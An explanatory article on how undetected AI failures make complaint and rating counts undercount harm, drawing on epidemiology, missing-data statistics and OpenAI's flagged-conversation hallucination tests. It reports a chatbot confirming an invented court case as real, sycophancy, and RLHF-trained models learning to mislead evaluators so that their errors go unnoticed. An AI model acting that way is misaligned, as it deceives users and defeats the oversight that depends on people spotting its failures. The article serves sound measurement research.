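# Undetected AI failures and the undercounting of harm

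## What a count of AI failures leaves out

An undetected AI failure is a wrong or unsuitable output of an AI system that neither the user nor any check in use has recognised. Such failures affect statistics as well as the people who rely on the outputs, because many figures on AI error depend on somebody noticing a problem and then complaining, clicking a thumbs-down button, correcting a draft or filing an incident report. A wrong answer that looks right prompts none of these responses. Figures based on complaints and corrections therefore tend to be too low, and the undercount is probably largest for failures that persuade or please the user. Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar difficulty in diseases that people carry without symptoms, and much of the vocabulary for describing undetected failures comes from them.

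In one well-documented example, a lawyer working on a New York injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca used ChatGPT for legal research for the first time, and it gave him court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them, *Varghese*, was a real case, ChatGPT said it was and gave a citation with a volume, page, court and year. The lawyer later attached the transcript to an affidavit, in which he wrote that he had not known the content could be false. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces the affidavit.

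Taken alone, that exchange looks successful because the user gets a direct answer with a reference. Software that scans logs for complaints would have counted it as a success. But in a lawsuit, the opposing side and the judge have their own reasons to look up cases, and in June 2023 the federal court in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* sanctioned the lawyers. Among other things, they had to write to every judge named on an invented opinion. A student or shopkeeper who asks a chatbot a legal question has no opposing counsel to check the answer, so an invented case may go unnoticed.

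### From failure to statistic

An AI failure is counted in a report on AI harm only if someone notices it, someone reports it, an organisation accepts and records the report, and someone attributes the resulting harm to the AI system. Cases are lost at every step.

A *failure* is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong or unsuitable by a stated standard, whether or not anyone notices. *Harm* is a loss or injury that follows from a failure, and many failures cause none. The choice of standard can exclude a case before anyone looks for it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, which poisoned him. His doctors suspected that the swap he had read about was meant for something like cleaning. A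 count of factual errors might therefore omit that answer, though a count of unsuitable advice would include it.

Deciding whether an output failed requires a *reference check*, which is the best available judgement made independently of the user's reaction. Looking up *Varghese* in a law library is one example. Nobody can check the bromide answer this way because the doctors never had the conversation log. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the patient's account believable, but it was a different answer to a different prompt.

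The *noticing rate* is the share of failures that the user or reviewer realises are failures. People often ask an AI system because they do not know the answer, so they are badly placed to judge the output, and checking it takes time that they hoped to save. Accepting or acting on a wrong output is called *overreliance*. Two tendencies contribute to it. In *automation bias*, people follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss a problem that the aid did not point out. In *sycophancy*, a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. A person can also notice the harm but miss the failure. The man with bromide poisoning, for example, came to the emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him.

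The *reporting rate* is the share of noticed failures that someone reports or marks. Rephrasing a question is usually quicker than reporting a bad answer. A professional who has passed an AI error on to others may prefer to correct it quietly, and many users will doubt that anyone reads the feedback.

A reported AI failure is counted only if the recipient accepts the report. The recipient may be unable to reproduce the output, may attribute the problem to user error, or may use a definition that excludes the case. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a case that was accepted. West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot in drafting a report that contained false information, and the report influenced a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match in Birmingham. The monitor listed the case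 because it classed this as harm to a community. If an officer had removed the false passage from the draft, the AI failure would have been the same, but the monitor would have had much less reason to list it.

The police case also shows that an error can be known well before it is attributed to AI. The chief constable repeatedly denied to parliament that AI tools had played any part, and admitted only weeks later that the false claim came from Copilot, as *Computing* reported in *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Until then, a careful observer who knew about the false claim would have recorded a police mistake and no AI failure. The match assessment received exceptional scrutiny. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. In the bromide case, attribution depended on a recovering patient's memory. The doctors had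 decided that bromide was the most likely cause before he mentioned ChatGPT, and if he hadn't, the case report would have described a man who bought a dangerous chemical on the internet.

Public health agencies draw a comparable sequence as a pyramid, with all infections at the base and the official statistic at the tip. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) distinguish *under-ascertainment*, where an infected person never seeks care, from *underreporting*, where the person sees a doctor but the case does not reach the authorities. Their worked example assumes that 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those who seek care enter the statistics. A thousand reported cases then represent roughly 3,300 infections. A person without symptoms is like a user who does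 not notice an AI failure, and a person who stays home with a mild illness is like a user who notices the failure but does nothing about it. Gibbons and colleagues count both as under-ascertainment, but for AI they are better kept apart because they need different remedies.

### Unnoticed, unflagged and undetected failures

User complaints, reviewers' corrections and the verdicts of *judge models* (AI models used to grade the outputs of other models) can be assessed like medical tests. Each has a *sensitivity*, the share of failures it flags, and a *specificity*, the share of sound outputs it does not flag. If 100 answers out of 1,000 are wrong, and users complain about 20 of the wrong ones and 9 of the sound ones, complaints have a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%.

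Real users' reactions seem to reveal only a small share of AI failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 62,557 of them. The user visibly reacted in 12% of the failed conversations and did not in 79%. In the other 9%, the user reacted to one problem and let another pass. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for overt signs would catch just 12% of failures. That figure is slightly too low, because the mixed conversations also contain an overt sign. With those included, users reacted in 21% of the failed conversations.

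There are reasons to treat even that figure as rough. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. The labels also weren't an independent check on whether a conversation had failed, because the model that assigned them used a list of signals that included the user's own frustration, corrections and thanks. Two labelling models agreed in 94% of cases when both used this list, but in only 86% when each read just the raw transcript.

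Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative about the models, but the share that were invisible is not, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

"Invisible" in this sense covers three situations that need separate names. An *unnoticed* failure is one the user mistakes for a sound output, as the lawyer did with *Varghese*. An *unflagged* failure leaves no complaint, correction or other sign in the record, though the user may have noticed it. For example, a user might ask for a spreadsheet formula, see that the total is wrong, close the window and search the web instead. Potts and Sudhof call this kind of unresolved ending a "walkaway", and it was the most common pattern in their data. An *undetected* failure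 is one that neither the user nor any check in use has recognised, which was true of the bromide advice for three months.

These categories overlap but are not the same. If a citation checker flags an invented case that the user has accepted, the failure is unnoticed but detected. The distinction matters in practice because a more prominent complaint button might prompt the spreadsheet user to complain but would not have helped the lawyer.

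Whether a failure counts as undetected depends on which checks are running. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes failures that a known but missing monitor would have caught from failures that no available signal could reveal. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as "silent", meaning they surfaced only after weeks or months, through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The share could be much higher among AI failures in general, but a sample of known incidents cannot show whether it is, because it excludes failures that never surfaced.

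### Detection bias

Ordinary under-reporting, in which every failure has the same chance of being recorded, makes the count too small but keeps its proportions, so the most common failure still tops the list. *Detection bias* distorts those proportions because the chance of being counted depends on the kind of failure, the system or the user. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 formatting errors and invents 1,000 sources, and users report a fifth of the formatting errors but only a hundredth of the invented sources. The company receives 200 complaints about formatting and 10 about sources, and it will probably assign its engineers to formatting.

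Detection bias is one of the many ways studies go wrong that medical researchers have long tried to classify. Jeff Aronson traces what appears to be the first such catalogue for observational research to David Sackett, who in 1979 listed 35 biases in sampling and measurement. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) define detection bias as systematic differences between study groups in how outcomes are detected, caused by people knowing who received which treatment. They separate the true outcome, Y, from the ascertained outcome, Y\*. A treatment may change Y, but it may also change how often patients see a doctor, which alters Y\* even if Y stays the same. The researcher has data only on Y\*. One of their examples is a study that linked statins to diabetes. People who start statins may have more appointments and so more chances to be tested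 for diabetes, which could explain part of the apparent risk.

Some outcomes are far more prone to undercounting than others. Núñez and Matthews exempt only death from any cause, and they rank anxiety, headache and fatigue among the most vulnerable. AI failures plausibly vary in a similar way. A crash makes a fault in code obvious, but people may never recognize mediocre career advice as a failure.

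Thyroid cancer shows how much uneven detection can distort a count. In the United States, doctors diagnose small papillary thyroid cancers 4.39 times as often in women as in men. In *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021) compared this with autopsies of 2,302 people who had no known thyroid disease. Pathologists had examined the whole gland whatever the person's history, so the autopsies were a strict reference check. The pathologists found these cancers in 14.0% of the women and 10.8% of the men, and the pooled odds ratio within studies was 1.07. Its confidence interval, 0.80 to 1.42, allows for a modest real difference but nothing close to a fourfold one. Death rates from thyroid cancer were also nearly equal. To explain the gap in diagnoses, LeClair and colleagues point to women's more frequent contact with doctors, and to doctors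 having learned to look for the disease in women.

Detection can also change over time. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) notes that recorded prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, when doctors began screening with a blood test, and fell after a 2012 recommendation against routine screening. Mortality did not track either change.

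A group can seem healthier than it is because it is examined less often. The Catalogue of Bias, in its entry *Detection bias*, cites a study in which current smokers had a lower recorded risk of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, than people who had never smoked, but had also had fewer skin examinations. An AI product could similarly seem safer than it is if its users seldom check its answers. A related problem, *verification bias*, occurs when only some of the people in a study receive the reference standard, the best available test for a condition. A company introduces this bias when it sends experts only the conversations that users complained about. The experts can tell which complaints were justified, but they don't see the failures in the other conversations.

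### Why noticing matters twice

A user who notices a failure can report it and may also be able to prevent the harm. Had the lawyer looked up *Varghese* before the filing, he might have clicked thumbs-down and dropped the citation. The provider would then have had a record of the failure, and the invented case would not have reached the court. He didn't look it up, so the provider received no complaint and the harm followed. Complaints therefore overrepresent failures that someone was able to correct, which is one reason an estimate of harm has to weight failures as well as count them.

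*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) provides some evidence for both effects by comparing WildChat users by their apparent skill with AI. The most fluent users met a failure in 64% of their conversations, and the least fluent in 24%. But 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent. The most fluent users also more often recovered part of what they had wanted. Counting only the failures labelled visible widens the gap between the groups from less than threefold to about thirteenfold, and omits most of the failures met by the users who needed the most help.

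Part of this contrast comes from how Potts and Sudhof measured fluency. An AI model inferred it from the same transcripts, and the strongest single sign of a less fluent user was passive acceptance of answers, so users who rarely object would be rated less fluent almost by definition. Fluent users also brought harder tasks, which may explain much of the higher failure rate among them. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for less fluent users.

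Noticing an error does not always prevent the harm. Potts and Sudhof label one pattern a "death spiral", in which the user keeps correcting the model and the model keeps returning much the same answer. A user may also discover an error only after sending a letter or taking a dose based on the model's answer, when they can still report the error but can no longer prevent its consequences.

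## How unnoticed failures distort totals, comparisons and trends

A short multiplication links the number of AI failures to the number of reports about them. Suppose a system gives a million answers and 5% of them are failures, which makes 50,000. Users notice 60% of those, or 30,000, and report one in ten of the failures they notice. The company receives 3,000 reports. In general:

*reports = outputs × failure rate × noticing rate × reporting rate*

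The equation holds by definition because each rate is a share of what remained after the previous step. For now, it assumes that the company accepts every report and that nobody complains about a sound answer. A company normally knows only how many outputs and reports there were. To calculate the failure rate, it would also need the noticing and reporting rates, which it can't determine from complaints alone.

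Now compare this system, A, with a newer one, B, which fails slightly less often but whose failures are much harder to spot.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 4% |
| Failures | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Noticing rate | 60% | 20% |
| Noticed failures | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Reports (10% of noticed failures) | 3,000 | 800 |
| Unnoticed failures | 20,000 | 32,000 |

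Reports fall by 73%, but failures fall by only 20%, and unnoticed failures rise by 60%. Whether B is safer depends on how much harm an unnoticed failure does compared with one the user catches.

A fails 1.25 times as often as B, but its users notice three times as large a share of failures as B's users do, so A collects 3.75 times as many reports. The company sees only the reports, which exaggerate the difference in failure rates. B's failure rate could rise to almost 15%, three times A's, and B would still draw fewer reports.

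### Which failures end up in the reports

The apparent mix of failures is also distorted when users notice some kinds less often than others. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors, half of them stated confidently and half hedged with phrases such as "I'm not certain". If users notice 15% of the confident errors and 60% of the hedged ones, they notice 75 confident errors and 300 hedged ones. Confident errors then make up only 20% of the noticed errors, although they are half of all errors.

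Counting only noticed errors can mislead a company about which repairs are working. If an AI system makes 500 hedged errors and 500 confident ones, people might notice 300 of the hedged errors but only 75 of the confident ones. Halving either kind removes 250 errors, but halving the hedged errors cuts the noticed total by 40%, from 375 to 225, while halving the confident errors cuts it by only 10%. If a new writing style turned every hedged error into a confident one, noticed errors would drop to 150 with no gain in accuracy.

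Subjects probably differ in a similar way. Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common uses of ChatGPT in their sample, visible failures were most over-represented in software development. They suggest that many of these users are experts who can spot a mistake and tend to point it out. A company that ranked subjects by complaints might therefore conclude that its chatbot is worse at programming than at, say, lifestyle advice, only because bad code is easier to recognise.

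### When complaint counts can be compared

Complaint counts support valid comparisons between systems, users or periods if people notice and report failures at the same rates in each, even if those rates are low or unknown. If users notice 20% of failures in both of two systems and report 10% of those, each count is 2% of the true number and the ratio between the counts is correct. Strictly, only the product of the two rates has to match, but a fall in noticing is unlikely to be exactly offset by a rise in reporting.

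Training a model on human approval can break this condition. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They used it to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After the models were trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct.

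In a separate analysis, Wen and colleagues included only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training. If undecided evaluators count as having noticed the error, the noticing rate fell from 59% to 35% in one question-answering experiment, from 53% to 30% in another, and from 70% to 52% in programming. If the failure and reporting rates stayed constant, these drops would cut complaints by 26% to 44%. The models are old and the evaluators were looking for errors, so the exact rates would not apply to a current chatbot. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of approval, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval caused the drops.

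More fluent writing can also hide errors. Before the training, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for option A and end by arguing for B, which revealed the error. After the training, its arguments were more consistent. A company that improves its model's prose may therefore get fewer complaints even if the model's answers are no more accurate.

Growing trust could have the same effect without any change to the model. If users check a quarter of the answers in their first month and an eighth a year later, complaints will roughly halve even if the failure rate stays constant. Trust may also grow because the system has improved. The failure rate and the share of failures that users notice then both fall, so complaints fall faster than failures do. Complaints per failure will also fall if the product spreads from enthusiasts to people who rarely question an answer.

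Users' reporting habits vary by task and by point in the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a production chatbot, describes users who skipped the thumbs-up button after an early clarifying question and clicked it at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. Some of that may reflect real differences in quality, but a shift in what people use the chatbot for could change its average rating even if its answers for each task stayed just as good.

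A dispute about Covid surveys concerned whether a biased count can still show a trend. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination records. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. Its error grew from a few percentage points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so it overstated the pace of vaccination as well as the level. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points in May.

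In *Big data, big problems*, the Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), argued that they had built it to detect changes, and that a biased survey can do so if the bias stays constant or changes slowly. In most states, the rank correlation over time between the survey and the official figures was above 0.8. That is a fairly weak test, though, because the share of people who have had a first dose can hardly fall. Any steadily rising series would have a high rank correlation with the official figures, even if it rose much too fast.

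A sudden jump in complaints about an unchanged AI product is probably good evidence that failures have increased, because users' habits seldom change overnight. A slow decline over a year is weaker evidence of improvement. A drop on the day a new model launches is also weaker evidence, since the new model's failures may be harder to spot.

### Data that are missing for a reason

Statisticians would call this a missing data problem. Every answer is either sound or a failure, but the company learns which only when a user reacts. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to be missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* defines data as *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of being missing. Data are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on things the analyst can see, such as the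 topic of a question. They are *missing not at random* if, even after accounting for those things, the chance depends on the missing value itself. User feedback is missing not at random, because whether an answer failed affects whether anybody reacts to it.

Ratings alone can't show what share of answers were satisfactory. Suppose a million answers receive 10,000 thumbs up and 20,000 thumbs down. These ratings would result if 90% of the answers were satisfactory and about 1.1% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users clicked. They would also result if 50% were satisfactory and the two groups clicked 2% and 4% of the time. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe the difficulty as two equations with three unknowns: the share of satisfactory answers and the response rates of the two groups.

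Morandi and Viswanathan took about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had graded, hid the grades and simulated users who clicked more readily when dissatisfied. GPT-4 had rated 62% of the answers satisfactory, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Five statistical models estimated the satisfactory share from the same clicks, with results ranging from 30% to 85%. The closest estimate, 55%, relied on outside assumptions about how often people click. Another model missed by 26 points yet fitted the observed clicks almost equally well, so the fit did not reveal the error.

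Real feedback is even harder to interpret. The simulated users always rated correctly, but a real user may give a thumbs up to a wrong answer, so the rate at which users notice wrong answers becomes a fourth unknown.

Counting silence as success is a guess about missing data, as is any other rule for scoring silence. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from users' reactions, which a separate component interprets. The guide for one version of this component scored moving silently to the next request as a half-weight "yes", although in use the component mostly judged such reactions unclear. Warm thanks after a failed attempt could also pass as approval. The next version treated neither reaction as a clear verdict. The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) stresses that conclusions from incomplete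 data always rest on untestable assumptions about the missing values.

### Verification bias

Missing verdicts also cause verification bias, which can make a weak test look strong. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5.

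Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. The scan missed five cases in that tenth, so it probably missed about 45 more in the rest. After allowing for everyone who had no biopsy, Cronin and Vickers put the sensitivity at 57% and the specificity at 91%, which means the scan misses 43% of cases rather than 9%.

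Begg and Greenes described the bias in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers used their correction, which assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the available data cannot test that assumption. The bias has been easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it, unrecognised, in 26% of 145 studies, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

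The distortion is greatest when a company's experts review only the conversations that users complained about. Every failure they confirm then has a complaint attached, so users appear to have reported 100% of failures.

If experts read the complaints and a lenient judge model reads the remaining conversations, those conversations will look better than they are. De Groot and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. The researchers planned X-rays for patients whose result suggested a fracture and follow-up phone calls for the others. When de Groot and colleagues re-estimated the results against X-rays alone, the test's reliability in ruling out fractures fell below the 97% that the researchers had wanted.

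### Why more reports do not solve the problem

Collecting more complaints makes a biased estimate more precise but no less biased. With ten times as many users, system A would receive 30,000 reports and B 8,000. Chance would matter less in both counts, but A would still appear 3.75 times as bad. Encouraging people to report also can't reveal failures they don't notice. Even if users reported every failure they noticed, B's 40,000 failures would produce only 8,000 reports.

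Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average that leaves part of a population out:

*error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of recorded cases and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest. The important term is ρ, the correlation between a case's value and whether it gets recorded. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but self-selection doesn't, and in a large population even a tiny correlation causes a large error in the estimate.

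Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for stated support for Donald Trump in a 2016 survey. If 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that bias, the error would have been roughly 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has about the same typical error.

Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated national vaccine uptake only about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. Reinhart and Tibshirani object that such figures apply only to that task. Ranking the states as well as the survey did in late March would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000. Complaints may also help show which features annoy people, but experts could estimate the overall failure rate better by checking a few hundred randomly chosen AI answers than by using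 a million ratings.

### When complaints overstate failure

The opposite error occurs when people complain about sound answers. Suppose users object to one sound answer in a thousand. System A then receives 950 unjustified complaints on top of its 3,000 justified ones. System B receives 960 on top of 800, so more than half of its complaints are unjustified. As real failures become rarer, unjustified complaints make up a larger share of the total.

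Some experiments suggest that people do doubt correct outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. In comparisons between a planted error and a correct assessment, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time and were at least as sceptical of the correct assessment the other 23%. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied a classifier that shows users the features behind its prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that mistakes in those features could lead people to reject a correct prediction, though letting users correct the features seemed to reduce the effect.

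Ratings can also both undercount failures and exaggerate the failure rate. If 90% of the answers in the thumbs example were satisfactory, the 20,000 thumbs down represent only a fifth of the 100,000 bad answers. Yet two thirds of all ratings are negative, so anyone who took them as typical would think the system failed 67% of the time instead of 10%. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real deployment in which feedback implied that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. That estimate comes from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, so it isn't an independent check.

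Closer scrutiny by users raises the number of complaints, even when every complaint is justified. If a news story about invented sources makes B's users more careful, and they notice 40% of failures instead of 20%, reports double from 800 to 1,600 while the number of failures stays at 40,000. The new count is closer to the actual number of failures, but a chart of monthly complaints would make it look as though the system had started failing twice as often.

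## User complaints, ratings and flagged conversations as measures of error

Developers collect user feedback despite these distortions because it is cheap and comes from real tasks, including many that no tester would have thought of. Potts and Sudhof write that product teams generally monitor satisfaction scores, completion rates and response times, and then also have to read many individual conversations. OpenAI builds a test for later models from conversations that users have flagged.

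A flagged conversation is better evidence of error than a thumbs-down rate. It contains the question, the answer and sometimes the user's objection, so an expert can check whether the answer was wrong. One confirmed case proves that the system can fail in that way. A rate is harder to interpret, even if users notice every failure. If 1,000 answers receive 15 thumbs down and 45 thumbs up, the thumbs-down rate is 1.5% of answers or 25% of ratings. A pop-up asking every user for a rating would probably raise the first figure but lower the second, because many satisfied users who normally ignore the buttons would click thumbs up.

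A company can compare two versions of a chatbot more fairly by giving them to randomly chosen groups of users in the same week, so that the groups have similar tasks and similar habits of complaining. But users may still notice one version's errors more often than the other's, partly because some errors are more convincing. In the earlier example of systems A and B, B would still receive about a quarter as many complaints as A, although it fails four fifths as often. Counting thumbs up as well doesn't solve the problem, since people sometimes give high ratings to conversations that harm them.

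### OpenAI's test of flagged conversations

A system card is a developer's published report on an AI model's abilities and risks. The section on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a single test. It uses ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. For example, if a user flagged an answer that gave the wrong year for a treaty, and the new model gives the right year but invents a signatory, it has avoided the flagged error but still made a factual error.

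Grading a model's new answers to flagged conversations improves on counting complaints in one respect. The grading doesn't depend on the user's reaction to the new answer, so an error counts even if it would have fooled the user. But a conversation enters the set only if somebody noticed an error in the old answer. The lawyer in the Avianca case wouldn't have flagged his conversation while he was preparing his filing, because he believed the citation.

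GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, made slightly fewer factual errors on this test than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's wording suggests that repeated errors fell by more percentage points than errors overall. If so, more of the new answers must have avoided the flagged error but contained a different one. OpenAI warns that the set contains cases especially prone to hallucination and does not represent all traffic. A simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT traffic apparently found more fabricated facts with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, although OpenAI considered the rate very low and the judge model imprecise.

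OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a stronger warning. OpenAI expects error rates on the flagged conversations to be much higher than in actual use, and cautions against treating them as production rates. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. OpenAI was still using the test in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

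An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), gave figures for a similar comparison. The model, which became ChatGPT's default in May, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on especially challenging flagged conversations. It made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Because the two sets of prompts differ, the percentages can't show whether the model improved less on errors that users notice.

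Both figures are relative reductions, and OpenAI gives neither the starting rates nor the number of prompts. A drop from 30 inaccurate claims per 100 answers to about 19 would be a 37.3% reduction, and so would a drop from 3 to about 2. Answer length may also matter, since OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter. If the evaluators counted inaccurate claims per answer, a model that made 37% fewer claims, both accurate and inaccurate, would score 37% better without becoming more reliable.

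An example in the same announcement shows how much can depend on the grading rule. A user shares a flawed solution to an equation and asks whether it looks okay. GPT-5.5 Instant first calls it correct, then finds the mistake and solves the equation correctly. GPT-5.3 Instant wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. Under a literal reading of the "any error" measure in the later system cards, both answers fail. The newer model's answer is clearly more useful, but a user who read only its first line would still have left with the wrong solution.

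### The 4.2% hallucination rate

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed error rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The Next Web (2026) reported this simply as a fall in the model's hallucination rate, but the launch page doesn't explain which prompts the benchmark uses. If they are the flagged conversations, the rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 4.2% by OpenAI's own account, but it could be higher if the prompts are easier than ordinary requests.

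The published figures also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Within about three hours, Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. By the next evening, both were back to their original values. Astra's relative improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was 66% under the original figures and 79% under the temporary ones.

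OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points. That is about as large as the entire 4.2%, though it would hardly matter for a score of 60%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card omits the number of test items. With 500 items, 4.2% would mean 21 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 6%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.7% to 4.8%. Neither interval accounts for changes in the model's settings or inconsistent grading.

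### How a test built from old failures can exaggerate progress

A test made from an old model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Part of the reason is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more typical ones. A model's answers to the same question usually vary, so any given error may be partly due to chance.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts. It gets 60% of the 1,000 hardest prompts wrong and 5% of the rest, and a company makes a test from the 1,050 prompts it got wrong. The company then runs the test on the same model and on a new one that errs half as often on every prompt.

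| | Hard prompts | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Old model's errors, which become the test | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Old model's errors when it takes the test | 360 | 23 | 383 (36%) |
| New model's errors on the test | 180 | 11 | 191 (18%) |

The old model's original answers on this test were all wrong, but when the same model takes the test again, it gets only 36% wrong. Measured against the original answers, it would seem to have eliminated almost two thirds of its errors without having changed. The new model gets 18% wrong, which would seem to be an 82% reduction by the same comparison, but the real reduction, from 36% to 18%, is 50%.

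Comparing fresh answers from both models gives the correct result, because 18% is half of 36%. OpenAI appears to do this, since its cards take comparison values from recent versions of earlier models. But 36% and 18% are far above the models' error rates across all 10,000 prompts, which are 10.5% and about 5.3%. A set of flagged conversations can therefore measure relative progress fairly well and still be useless for estimating how often a model fails.

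A test built from an old model's failures favors a new model, and generating fresh answers from both doesn't fix this when the errors are persistent. Suppose each model always fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 prompts are on both lists of failures. The models are equally accurate, but on the 100 prompts the old model fails, the new model fails only 40. It appears to make 60% fewer errors because the test excludes the 60 prompts that only it gets wrong.

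OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with another test in the Astra card, for which it used AI models to write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI notes that low scores for the older models are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. To test Astra against unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose output it had not used in training. It mentions no such precaution for the flagged conversations. If it also trained Astra on some of those conversations, part of the improvement might not carry over to other questions.

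The size of the selection effect in the flagged-case results depends on which models produced the flagged conversations. If all of them were older than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would be reasonably fair for those prompts. If GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the conversations, it would be at a disadvantage. OpenAI identifies the source models only as "prior models". The selection effect especially distorts the measure of repeated errors, because the model that produced a flagged error must have made it at least once.

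OpenAI could help settle the matter with a reverse test, collecting conversations that Astra's users flagged and giving them to GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra still made fewer errors on prompts chosen for its own failures, selection could not explain its lead. The existing set is better suited to checking that a new model doesn't repeat known mistakes.

### What Potts and Sudhof measured

Flagged conversations can't show how many failures users never flag. Potts and Sudhof tried to estimate something close to this with WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymized conversations. AI models found failures in 62,557 of 100,000 conversations and classed 79% of those failures as invisible.

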